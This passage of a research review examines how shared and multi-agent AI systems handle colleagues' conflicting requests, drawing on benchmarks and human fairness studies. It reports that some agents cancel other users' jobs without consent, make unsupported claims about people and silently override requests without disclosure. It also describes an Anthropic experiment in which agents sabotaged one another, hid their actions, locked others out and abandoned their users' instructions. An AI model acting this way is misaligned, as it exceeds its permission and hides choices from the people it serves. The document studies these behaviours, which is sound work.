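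The harness was most reliable at protecting confidential information. A simple program compares each outgoing reply with a list of protected text and blocks any reply that would send that text to the wrong person. None got through in the tests, which supports the advice to put an important restriction outside the conversation. A program can detect a password or an attempt to publish by someone other than Dana, but it can't as easily determine whether two colleagues' wishes are compatible.

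### When there are many ranks

A team of four needs few ranks for its people, but its agent also reads channel settings, files and standing instructions from different sources. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a model would normally treat a group chat's administrators, moderators and members as the same kind of user. They tested whether models can follow a longer ranking, in which each instruction has a number. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the lower number, or the later one if the numbers are equal.

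The benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. In the programming half, each task comes with 12 style instructions, such as whether to indent with two spaces, four spaces or tabs. On average, six of them should prevail. A model passes only if its program works and follows every instruction that should prevail. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent of all tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 percent.

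Those figures understate how accurate a model would be for a team with only one conflict to settle. If a model handled each of six instructions correctly 87 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all six right only 43 percent of the time. A more worrying result is that accuracy fell by more than 8 percent for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 when the researchers wrote the same ranking in a different format. Accuracy also fell as the number of levels grew, so a team has reason to keep its ranking short.

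Some models have trouble with even two levels of priority. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download, most of them both with and without written reasoning before the answer. Their benchmark, WhoWins, has 1,080 scenarios with instructions that contradict each other, for example by requiring five different capitalizations of the same field name. Reasoning generally helped the models follow numbered priorities. The best model followed the priorities in 98.5 percent of the replies in which it chose one of the options, but in only 87.1 percent of all replies, because it sometimes chose none. When all replies are counted, no model, with or without reasoning, kept even two levels in order 95 percent of the time.

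When nobody had numbered the priorities, some of these models often didn't follow a standing instruction. The researchers put a line labelled as the operator's policy at the very start, where developers usually put their rules, and a contradictory line in a later message. Among replies that chose an option, the Qwen 3 models followed the policy only 6 to 17 percent of the time. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which were trained to rank such messages, followed it 63 and 76 percent of the time. Ana's request for a notice that names a supplier conflicts in a similar way with Dana's standing rule against naming them. The study didn't cover the larger commercial models that most products use, so it shows that a model can fail to follow a standing rule, but not how often this happens in a product like Claude Tag.

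### Do models say that there is a conflict?

A model can apply a priority rule correctly without telling the person whose request it overrode. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with writing tasks that contain contradictory requirements, such as an e-mail that must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. When first told to look for contradictions, most commercial models did well. On a measure that penalises both missed contradictions and false alarms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3 out of 100 and GPT-4o 84.9. The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 91.5.

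The researchers then gave models such tasks without telling them to look for contradictions. When a task contained one or two, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning any conflict 97.5 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 96 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the conflict most often of the six models tested, but still in only 45 percent of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36 percent, and in the other 9 percent it made the choice itself and said so. When a task contained five or six contradictions, it asked 83 percent of the time. These models were therefore most likely to pass over a single disagreement like Ana and Ben's.

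When GPT-4o was instructed to check for conflicts and ask about them, it asked about the contradiction in 96 of 100 tasks that contained one, up from 1 without the instruction. But it also asked about a conflict in 40 of 100 tasks that had none. If one in ten requests to the team's agent contained a conflict, then at these rates the agent would ask about 9.6 of the 10 conflicts in every 100 requests and raise 36 false alarms. Almost four out of five questions would be needless, and Dana would probably start answering without reading them.

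Laddha and colleagues also counted how often models mentioned a conflict. Among replies that followed one of two contradictory instructions, at most 2.92 percent flagged the conflict or hedged. They found these replies by searching for typical phrases, so they may have missed some with unusual wording. Many of the tasks also required only an action, such as writing a file, which gives a model little occasion to comment.

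When a model doesn't report a conflict and has no priority rule to apply, the order of the instructions strongly affects which one it follows, as both studies found. In WhoWins, models followed the first of two contradictory lines between 72 and 95 percent of the time when both were in the same message, and between 23 and 63 percent of the time when they were in separate messages. In ConInstruct, by contrast, models were more likely to follow a requirement that came later in the same message. GPT-4o satisfied an added requirement 43 percent of the time when it came after the one it contradicted, and 24 percent of the time when it came before. The two studies used different models and tasks, which may explain the difference.

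For a shared agent, this means a developer can unintentionally change whose request prevails. If Ana writes before Ben, the order may favor Ana when the software passes both messages to the model together, but Ben when it passes them separately. Neither of them would know that the choice depended on how the software passed on their messages.

Neither benchmark involved colleagues, so the low rates of disclosure may not carry over directly. A person who contradicts herself may have made a mistake or changed her mind, and a model can reasonably guess what she wants. When Ana and Ben contradict each other, their names are a clue that two people are involved, so a good model might take more care. On the other hand, the contradictions in these tests were plain and usually close together in a short text, while real colleagues' requests may be hours apart, in different threads, or contradictory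 only in their consequences. Being good at spotting contradictory sentences wouldn't help an agent notice that Chika's report competes with the outage work.

In ConInstruct, the user can count the sentences in her e-mail and see that it breaks one of her own requirements. A colleague whose request is overridden often can't check the result this way, so disclosure matters more when an agent is shared. Existing tests don't directly measure how often a shared agent would disclose its choice.

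### Missed questions and needless questions

The earlier studies that *AgentAbstain* reviews mostly found that models ask too few questions. In one, ten models tended to answer without asking for clarification, and the problem worsened as conversations got longer. In another, agents that lacked a piece of information tended to invent it. But a test that only counts the questions an agent should have asked and didn't would favor an agent that asks about everything. *AgentAbstain* therefore pairs each case in which an agent should hold back with a similar one in which it should act.

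In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error. They took 300 programming and database tasks that good models can usually solve, and hid or muddled information the agent needs. Each task has three to five of these gaps. Across all tasks, 42 percent of the gaps are missing facts, 36 percent are ambiguous requests and 22 percent are contradictions, as when one requirement gives administrators a special privilege and guidance from another source contradicts it. The contradictions are the most similar to a conflict between colleagues.

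The agent can ask a simulated person questions at any time. If a question addresses one of the gaps, the person answers it. Otherwise, the person says only that the question was irrelevant. For each model, the following table gives the share of gaps that none of its questions addressed and the share of its questions that addressed no gap.

| Model | Database: gaps missed | Database: needless questions | Programming: gaps missed | Programming: needless questions |
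|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 44.7% | 76.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 45.7% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8% | 45.7% | 65.4% | 73.7% |

No model did well at both finding gaps and avoiding needless questions. Claude Opus 4.6 found the most gaps in the database tasks, but in the programming tasks it missed about two thirds of the gaps, and most of its questions were needless. It solved 90.7 percent of the database tasks when it had all the information from the start, but only 39.3 percent when it had to ask for what was missing.

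Models make both errors at once, so better judgement could catch more problems without taking more of anyone's time. Suppose Dana can settle six questions an hour and receives five from an agent that performs as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the database tasks. About 2.7 of the five are useful, and these cover 61 percent of the matters on which the agent needs her. If the agent asked one question about each such matter and no others, she would receive about 4.4 an hour. In the simple queue described earlier, the average time until she settles a question would fall from 60 minutes to 38, and the agent would miss nothing it needed to ask about.

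Training can improve this judgement. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking about real gaps and avoiding irrelevant questions, and the model got better at asking questions and at completing tasks. The improvement carried over between programming and database tasks.

The number of gaps an agent finds also depends on when it looks. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11 percent when it had to rely on the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements were often in the description. An agent could therefore check for contradictory requests before it starts work, but it would have to keep checking for problems that appear later. For example, it might discover only while preparing Ana's notice that the status page also sends an e-mail to every subscriber.

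These figures probably understate the number of needless questions in daily work, because every task in HiL-Bench requires several questions, whereas many requests to a shared agent need none. The benchmark also makes the answer easy to get, since one person knows it and nobody else disputes it. An agent that asks Ana whether to publish the notice also gets a clear answer, but she may not be the right person to ask.

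Most of the questions that more recent models ask are still not about what the user left out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. In information tasks, where most of the omissions occur, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0 percent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8 percent) asked a clarifying question in more than 5 percent of cases. Of the 609 questions asked by all the models together, 24 percent concerned something the user had left out, 53 percent concerned something the user had already said, and 23 percent were unrelated to any requirement.

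The agents did respond to explicit instructions about checking. In tasks that required an action, they asked in 78 percent of cases when the user wanted to review the step first, and in 16 percent when the user told them to go ahead. This supports Anthropic's advice to tell the agent which decisions it must bring back. For Ana and Ben, an instruction to "show Ben every notice before it goes out" may work better than relying on the agent to notice a conflict. Ben would also see notices he has no objection to, so the instruction makes most sense for steps that are rare or hard to undo.

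Asking a question also helps only if the answer is useful. In PersonaCUABench, 9 percent of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task, and agents that received such an answer scored less than half as well as the others. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) compares simulated users with real ones in planning tasks such as assigning nurses or scheduling drivers. Four leading models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that would change the best plan and 32 to 41 percent of similar-sounding facts that wouldn't, so they were only slightly more likely to uncover the facts that mattered.

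The researchers then collected 79 sessions with 19 people. In 43 percent of cases where the agent proposed a wrong plan, people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. The simulated user's replies did so in 7 percent of cases before any adjustment to make it more realistic. Benchmarks with cooperative simulated users may therefore overestimate how much information an agent gets by asking. For example, if the agent shows Ben a draft notice and he answers only "not yet", it can't tell whether he objects to the timing, to a promise about the fix, or to publishing anything at all.

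## Simulated teams: one shared agent, separate agents and a named leader

If Ana and Ben each had a personal agent, they would not need to share a thread, but their two agents would still have to deal with the conflicting requests. Paliskara and colleagues compared personal agents with a shared one in the four simulated workplaces of *Worse Together*. Three of these, all but the merge queue, make up a benchmark of 74 scenarios called MAMUBench.

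### Four workplaces with scripted users

| Workplace | What people share | People | Scenarios | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research cluster | An overnight allowance of tokens | 4 to 16 | 25 | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible |
| Merge queue | One or two machines that test code before a release | 4 | 3 | Value of merged corrections, as a share of the best possible |
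| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 17 to 52 | 24 | The urgent patient gets a slot in time, and the displaced patient gets a new one |
| Group orders | One food order, reservation or trip | 4 to 16 | 25 | The final order honors one person's particular request |

Separate agents can message one another in a *peer-to-peer team* but not in a *silent team*. The researchers tested up to five Claude, GPT and Qwen models, usually with 20 or more runs of each scenario.

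The users are scripts. In one cluster scenario, four researchers want 288 million tokens from an allowance of 100 million. Nadia has 40 jobs that supply evidence for an executive review on Monday. Viktor has ten experiments for a paper, and the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 jobs are routine checks, and Rosa's large job can wait until Friday. Nobody ranks these jobs, so the agents must infer what matters from the deadlines and consequences the users mention. The results are scored with values the agents never see.

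Asking these users doesn't help much. Nadia has two prepared replies, one asking for coverage as complete as possible and one saying to drop her highest-numbered jobs first. In a group dinner order, all four colleagues say they are busy and tell the agent to decide without waiting for them. The study therefore measures how well agents arbitrate, but it gives little evidence on whether they should refer conflicts to people, because hardly anyone in the scripts is available to settle one.

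The shared agent did better than the peer-to-peer team in every workplace. The table gives percentages for the two Claude models:

| Workplace | Opus 5, shared | Opus 5, separate | Sonnet 5, shared | Sonnet 5, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research cluster | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |
| Group orders | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

### A budget that nobody cuts

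All jobs in the cluster start automatically, so an agent that waits is choosing to let them run. If nobody intervened in Nadia's scenario, the jobs would use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the allowance in a little over five hours. Each job needs about 15 hours, so all of them would stop roughly a third of the way through, and nobody would get a result. A plan that runs all of Nadia's jobs and the first five of Viktor's needs only 99 million tokens. But somebody has to stop Omar's and Rosa's jobs early enough to save the tokens, and no agent has a clear reason to stop its own user's jobs. Silent teams reached 7 percent of the best possible result with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5.

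Larger teams stalled even when their agents could communicate. Between teams of four and teams of sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 96 percent of runs with sixteen GPT-5.6 Terra agents, no agent attempted anything in the final third. Larger teams also scored lower and spent more tokens on jobs they never finished. Their jobs were different from those of the smaller teams, so size may not be the only cause.

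Some agents instead cut their colleagues' jobs, since the software lets any agent cancel any job. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so the cuts that raised the team's total hurt particular users. A shared agent may make the same cuts, though nobody would call them takeovers. Omar loses his jobs either way, and the score doesn't depend on whether anyone tells him why.

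The researchers also measured how evenly the results fell on four users. If $x_i$ is the share of the possible benefit that user $i$ receives, their index is

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{4\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The index is 1 when everybody receives the same share and 0.25 when one person receives everything. Under the researchers' scoring, Viktor's first five experiments bring him 81.5 percent of his benefit. The plan that favors him and Nadia gives Omar and Rosa nothing, so its index is about 0.49. Rosa offered to wait, though, so the plan may be less unfair than it looks. An even split would give her 25 million of the 90 million tokens she needs, which probably wouldn't finish even the first half of her job.

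### What a leader adds

The researchers then gave the Claude teams in the cluster a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version, only the leader could change jobs. In the other, it advised, and the users told their agents to follow its decisions. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, the leader also beat the shared agent in teams of four and eight, but not in the largest teams.

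This is weak evidence that a leader with separate agents is better than a shared agent. The researchers told every leader to put tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, but they asked the shared agent only to do its best for everyone. A shared agent with the leader's instructions might have done just as well, but they didn't test one. Technical failures also removed many runs. For Sonnet 5 with four users, only 79 of 200 runs counted when the leader controlled the jobs and ranked them by value.

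The merge queue gives a better idea of which part of the leader's job matters. In its hardest scenario, four corrections need 130 minutes on one test machine, and the release freezes after 105 minutes, so one correction has to wait. The agents know that not everything will fit. In some versions they also receive the release manager's order of priority. The results are percentages of the best possible value:

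| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One shared agent, without the order | 79 | 79 |
| Separate agents | 65 | 55 |
| Separate agents and a leader without guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Separate agents with the order | 97 | 67 |
| Separate agents with the order; the last correction drops out | 83 | 95 |
| Separate agents and a leader, all with the order | 45 | 67 |
| The same, and the leader's first message drops the last correction | 95 | 96 |

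A leader without guidance made things worse. Opus 5's agents did very well without a leader once they knew the order, but Sonnet 5's agents also had to know that the last correction would not be merged. An order alone doesn't stop the fourth programmer's agent from starting a test that can no longer lead to a merge and that takes machine time from the others. The rows with an order rest on about five runs each, so only the large differences between them mean much.

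Under both budgets, somebody had to decide early what to drop. The release's manager could do that in one sentence before any agent started. Asking the manager would easily pass the referral test, since one answer settles the whole day's conflicts over the machine.

### An order placed before the message was read

The group orders failed for a different reason. In one scenario, Darius has celiac disease, but he doesn't want the team's dinner budget spent on the expensive dishes with certified gluten-free ingredients. He would rather have two plain side dishes so the others can eat properly. An order that follows his wishes costs $91.90, just under the $92 limit. A well-meaning agent that buys him the certified dish spends money he wanted to go toward his colleagues' meals.

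In 94 to 99 percent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request. But the request was in the text the agent was working from in only 47 to 67 percent of those runs. An agent doesn't see new messages until its next turn, and it may place the order before then. The final order met the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when the request was in that text and 19 to 36 percent of the time when it wasn't.

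Paliskara and colleagues reran the Claude teams' failures with various changes. The table shows how often the rerun honored the request:

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated leader can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Software blocks the order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each person's items and a confirmation from each agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

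Naming a leader changed almost nothing, because a leader can have unread messages like any other agent. The agents handling the group orders lacked a fact when they needed it, whereas the cluster needed a decision about whose work to drop. A team with one shared agent could use the same kind of check, with software that holds Ana's notice until the agent has read Ben's reply.

Written rules helped less. The researchers gave the agents house rules, including one against changing another person's items without first asking that person's agent. This raised the share of orders that honored the request from 44 to 58 percent for Opus 5 and from 37 to 61 percent for Sonnet 5, still well below the shared agent's share. More than 90 percent of the harmful changes to another person's items still came before any message from that person's agent.

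In 65 to 77 percent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one edit overrode the user's request. Among the runs with an override, the team had restored the request by checkout in 45 percent of Opus 5's and 36 percent of Sonnet 5's.

Agents also made unsupported claims about people, in 58 percent of team runs for Opus 5 and 53 percent for Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether agents in the cluster had consented when somebody stopped their jobs. The researchers didn't validate either judge against human ratings, so the true rates could be higher or lower. They calculated the overrides and main results mechanically from logs.

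The published counts of overrides and unsupported claims cover only the peer-to-peer teams, so they don't show that a shared agent would produce fewer of either. In Yang and colleagues' scheduling task, a single agent serving everyone announced an agreement that one participant had already ruled out.

### Facts spread over several agents

The clinic has a standing rule much like act and notify. An agent with an urgent patient may move another patient's routine appointment without permission. It must tell the desk that made the booking, find the displaced patient another slot, and call that patient to explain honestly why the appointment moved.

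When each patient explained everything in one call, separate agents came within about four percentage points of the shared agent for three of the five models. When patients gave the facts over several calls, often to different agents, the gap was between 8 and 36 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with 56.9 percent for separate agents and 92.6 percent for the shared agent. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models schedule meetings better through a single organizer.

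Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar result for group decisions. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four shared favored the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

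But the clinic's agents also failed when they had the facts. Of the patients that Opus 5's team missed when the facts were scattered, 80 percent had at least one agent who knew all the facts by the end, and 57 percent were booked on a later day because the team didn't move a routine appointment. Booking a later day avoids disturbing the person who holds the slot, but it still decides the conflict against the patient who needs care today.

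Clearer instructions removed the problem. The most effective set told the separate agents not to close an urgent call without a same-day booking, and to act on what they heard about a patient from someone else. Success rose to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5, compared with 84.3 and 74.2 percent for their shared agents. As with the leader in the cluster, the shared agents had received no such instructions. The scenarios, however, favored the shared agent, because the researchers had screened them for ones that a shared Sonnet 5 agent could handle well.

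With four of the five models, teams that couldn't exchange messages did as well as or better than teams that could. The silent teams could still read and write shared patient notes, which may have been enough for them to coordinate.

### Three instructions that nobody compared

In all four workplaces, agents could discover that others had claims on the same resource. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the agents did not know about each other at the start. Three copies of the same Claude model were told to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. Each copy ran on its own machine, and the program was on a fourth. There were 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

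Agents of every model soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged one another's work, hid what they were doing and sometimes locked the others out. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into force, passivity (all but one agent give up), truce and no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached some settlement within two hours. Some truces with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came about only after one agent had won by force and later reversed what it had done.

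In many of the runs that ended well, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. Anthropic doesn't report how often they asked, so the 98 percent doesn't tell us what share of conflicts reached a person. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest for the fastest version. The agent assigned to the language Rust favored the contest partly because it expected Rust to win, and the two losing agents abandoned their users' instructions.

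*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary posted on a personal blog, objects that such a truce drops what two of the three users asked for. The agents were polite, but they exercised hidden discretion. Whoever was responsible for the server could have prevented the conflict by naming a language at the start. The commentary also warns against treating the 98 percent as a real-world rate, because the researchers created the conflict deliberately and gave the agents unusually broad access.

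The experiment shows how badly things can go when three reasonable instructions contradict each other and no person knows it. It doesn't test a shared agent, which would receive all three instructions and could notice the contradiction before writing any code. A shared agent might still follow the latest instruction without telling anybody, but no other agent would be working against it. A shared agent comes closest to this situation when it runs colleagues' requests in separate sessions, as Claude Tag does with threads.

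Anthropic also tried naming a leader in another experiment, where up to 80 agents built a computer game together. Telling them to take assignments from a "CEO" made little difference, and the games were bad under every arrangement. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* attributes the small effect to the CEO having a title but no real powers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the advisory leader in the cluster had no exclusive powers either and still helped. That leader may have helped because one message is enough to divide a fixed budget, but not to coordinate building a game.

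### Negotiation, mediation and a formula

When the parties can bargain, the method of resolving a conflict also affects who gives way. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods using two Claude agents on a simulated power grid. One agent's goal was to save money by running diesel generators and drawing on the batteries, while the other's was to save the diesel and charge the batteries for emergencies. The agents negotiated directly, negotiated through a mediating agent, or submitted proposals to a program that computed a weighted average.

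In the fixed procedure, an agent gains weight by moving toward the last compromise. Its weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{distance from its first proposal to the last compromise}}{\text{distance from its current proposal to the last compromise}}$$

With two agents and only one number in dispute, this reward doesn't change the compromise. Suppose one agent wants 10 and the other wants 0, so the first compromise is 5. If the first agent moves to 6 and the second only to 1, their weights are 5 and 1.25, and the weighted average is (30 + 1.25) / 6.25 = 5 again. The procedure works better when there are two issues to trade. If each agent moves to 5 on the issue it cares less about and doesn't move on the other, the compromise becomes 7.5 on one and 2.5 on the other, and each gets most of what it cares about. The grid agents made a similar trade, with almost no diesel but some battery use.

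The table shows how close each side came to its own best outcome, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, averaged over 20 trials:

| Method | Cost | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediating agent | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Poudel and colleagues found that direct negotiation reached outcomes that couldn't be improved for one side without hurting the other. But these outcomes varied most between trials and shared the sacrifice least evenly. This doesn't show in the averages, because trials that favor one side can cancel out trials that favor the other. More structure made the results more even and predictable, but less efficient. In one random trial of each method, negotiation took five rounds and mediation took nine. The fixed procedure reached no agreement in ten rounds because the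 second agent refused to let the batteries discharge, so the last average became the decision.

All 20 trials used the same hour on the same grid, so they show little about other disputes. Ana and Ben could make a similar trade over what the notice promises about the fix.

### What scripted colleagues leave out

The scripted researchers are unusually honest. Rosa admits that Friday is fine and Omar calls his jobs routine, so an agent can easily rank their jobs. If Rosa lost her place every night because she was candid, she might start to describe her work as urgent, as Fickinger and colleagues' analysis would predict. But each run starts afresh, so the simulated Rosa never learns to do this, and the agents never face four people who all claim their work is critical.

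The scores also depend on there being a right answer, which the researchers set by deciding how much each job in the cluster was worth. In a real team, Viktor might dispute that an executive review matters more than his paper, and somebody with authority would have to settle that before anyone could say which plan was best. An agent that matched the researchers' ranking perfectly could still be wrong about how the team would rank the jobs.

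Interrupting a scripted user does no harm, because she has no concentration to lose and doesn't start approving things unread after the tenth question. She also doesn't mind losing, so a simulation can record that an agent stopped her job, but not whether a real person would accept the decision or work around the agent next time. At the end of the night, Omar's script has him ask how many of his jobs finished and which ones the agent dropped, but it includes no reaction to the answer.

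## Experiments with people: how automated decisions between colleagues are received

Whether a real person in Omar's position would accept losing his jobs may depend on whether the outcome was fair, whether he had a say in it, and whether anyone gave him reasons. Many experiments change two or three of these at once, so the effect of one can easily be mistaken for the effect of another.

### Chores divided by a website or by discussion

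For *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) brought 103 people to a kitchen laboratory in groups of two to five. The participants imagined that they shared a house and were expecting guests. They then divided up and did real chores, such as washing dishes, mopping the floor and sorting trash. Sixteen groups used Spliddit, a website that applies fair-division algorithms from economics. Each person privately entered how many times they would do one chore to avoid doing another once, and the site assigned the work. The other 17 groups had ten minutes to discuss how to divide the chores.

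On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the fairness of their own share at 6 after a discussion and 4.76 after using the website. They rated the result for the whole group at 6 and about 4, respectively. Doing the chores didn't change their minds.

Spliddit's algorithm is meant to give each person a workload that, by their own ratings, equals everyone else's. An earlier study in the same paper suggests why that wasn't enough. Fifty-five people used the site to divide rent, chores, snacks or the credit for winning a game, and 30 percent rated the fairness of their own result 4 or lower, which includes the neutral midpoint. In interviews, about two thirds wanted the things themselves divided equally, even if everyone's preferences had been met. Some entered extreme numbers, such as preferring to cook ten times rather than dust once, and this skewed the result for the whole group. Others adjusted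 their numbers to help someone else, which the algorithm couldn't detect.

People who discussed the chores could hear what the others wanted and refuse a chore, and they may also have ended up with a better division. The experiment therefore shows that they preferred discussion, but not which of these features they valued. The interviews suggest that consent mattered. One participant who got the worse deal still called it fair because they had volunteered. About a quarter of those who had a discussion assumed that the others, having agreed to their chores, were satisfied.

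The ratings also leave out the time a discussion takes. A ten-minute discussion among five people uses 50 minutes of working time, and a team wouldn't want to spend that long on every conflict over a test machine.

### Two nurses and one day off

Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, came closer to testing the value of having a say by itself. They gave 51 health workers, mostly in Germany, short descriptions of a conflict in which the participant and a colleague want the same day off and one of them has to work. Some participants read that the scheduling system decided, while the others read that it asked the two colleagues to find a solution and they decided together. Both versions ended with one sentence of explanation. The participant got the day off in some cases and had to work in others.

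Joint decisions scored 4.84 out of 7 for fairness and the system's decisions 4.33. The paper reports this difference as significant, but the published test statistic corresponds to a probability of about 7.5 percent in an ordinary two-sided test, so the evidence is fairly weak. The descriptions also assumed that the two colleagues reached agreement, so the experiment doesn't show how fair people would find a discussion that ended in a quarrel, as Ana and Ben's might.

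The grounds for a decision made a larger difference than who made it:

| Argument for the day off | Fairness when it prevailed | Fairness when it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Need, such as a doctor's appointment | 5.06 | 4.07 |
| Equality, such as having had few free weekends | 4.57 | 4.68 |
| Reward for effort, such as standing in for sick colleagues | 4.11 | 4.99 |

Before seeing any cases, the participants had explained in their own words what fair scheduling means. Thirty-six of the 51 mentioned equality, and only 22 mentioned need. A team could therefore agree on equal treatment as its priority rule and then find the result unfair as soon as somebody has an urgent reason. Requests to a shared agent are less personal than requests for a day off, but a team might similarly change its mind if equal turns on the test machine delayed the repair of an outage.

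The same paper includes interviews with three nurses, who complained about human planners too. One objected, "You cannot just decide over my head". People may therefore resent automated decisions partly because they weren't asked. The shift experiment can't separate this from resentment of automation itself, because it compares a system with colleagues deciding for themselves and not with a supervisor, who would often make the decision.

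Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, compared how people perceived algorithms and human decision-makers in four managerial decisions, some requiring mechanical skills and others human skills. According to *Ruled by robots* (2024), people judged algorithms less fair and less trustworthy in the tasks requiring human skills, because the algorithms seemed to lack intuition and subjective judgment. Other research it surveys found that people willingly give algorithms analytical tasks but resist their use in social and moral ones, though they generally consider algorithms' decisions more objective. If that holds for colleagues, they would accept an agent's decision about who uses the test machine first more readily than its decision about who works at Christmas.

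### When there is little to negotiate

A later experiment describes the negotiation in more detail. Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl (2022), in *Experiential Benefits of Interactive Conflict Negotiation Practices in Computer-Supported Shift Planning*, asked 94 health workers to imagine four scheduling conflicts. For 41 of them, the system settled each conflict automatically. The other 53 read that the colleagues first looked for a solution themselves, and that the system decided only if they found none. The descriptions never revealed who got the day off, so the ratings concern the process. These are the averages for fairness, again out of 7:

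| Situation | Colleagues try first | System decides |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could move a private appointment | 4.85 | 4.10 |
| Another ward might help, or two people could split the shift | 4.85 | 3.59 |
| Many want Christmas off, and the team has an informal rule | 5.51 | 4.15 |
| Two people want to join a company outing, and nobody can replace them | 4.49 | 4.44 |
| All four | 4.92 | 4.07 |

Only the differences in the second and third rows were individually significant, and there was almost no difference in the last row. Having a say seems to matter most when people can use it to find a solution that the system would miss, and to matter little when one of them must lose anyway. The outing also differed from the other situations in ways that may have affected the results. One participant pointed out that Christmas is more important.

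The explanation fits Ana and Ben fairly well, since they are the most likely to think of the short notice that might suit them both. If Ben and Chika need the same machine for the same hour and neither can reschedule, discussion may only delay the decision.

People also expected the negotiated process to be better for team spirit (4.60 against 3.76). According to the paper's abstract, the effects were positive on every measure, but the results show no overall difference in how people felt or in how well the process met their psychological needs. On those two measures, there was a benefit only in the situation with help from another ward.

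The comparison favors asking the requesters first and having a system decide if they can't agree, but it doesn't show that colleagues should have to settle everything themselves. Uhde and colleagues recount an earlier case in which a hospital left almost the whole schedule to more than 70 nurses. Eventually, some shifts were understaffed, the nurses stopped taking part, and the head nurse went back to the old process.

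### A guaranteed share of the turns

People may also judge an agent by what it gives them, even if they have no say. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, tested this with 282 people who played the puzzle game Tetris online in pairs. Each pair worked toward a joint score. In each of 30 turns, an algorithm decided who would place the next seven pieces. It guaranteed each player 25, 33 or 50 percent of the turns, depending on the group, and gave the remaining turns to the player with the higher rating:

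$$\text{rating}_i = \bar r_i + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is player $i$'s average score so far, scaled to run from about 0 to 1, $n_i$ is the number of turns she has had, and $T$ is 30. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which keeps the algorithm from dropping a player after a few bad turns. A player with 20 turns gets a bonus of 0.82 and a player with 10 turns gets 1.17, a difference of about a third of a point, which can outweigh a considerable difference in skill.

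The bonus makes the shares more equal even without a guaranteed minimum. In trial runs, a version with no minimum divided the pieces much as the 25 percent version did, so the researchers dropped it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to a very unequal division.

Even so, the weaker player of each pair trusted the system more with a guarantee of 33 percent than with 25 percent. Their trust didn't differ significantly between 50 and 25 percent. Nor did their ratings of fairness differ significantly between the three versions, although in the 25 percent version they rated their own share at 3.97 and the stronger players rated theirs at 4.82. One participant who noticed that the better player got more turns commented: "Which makes sense but was why it felt unfair."

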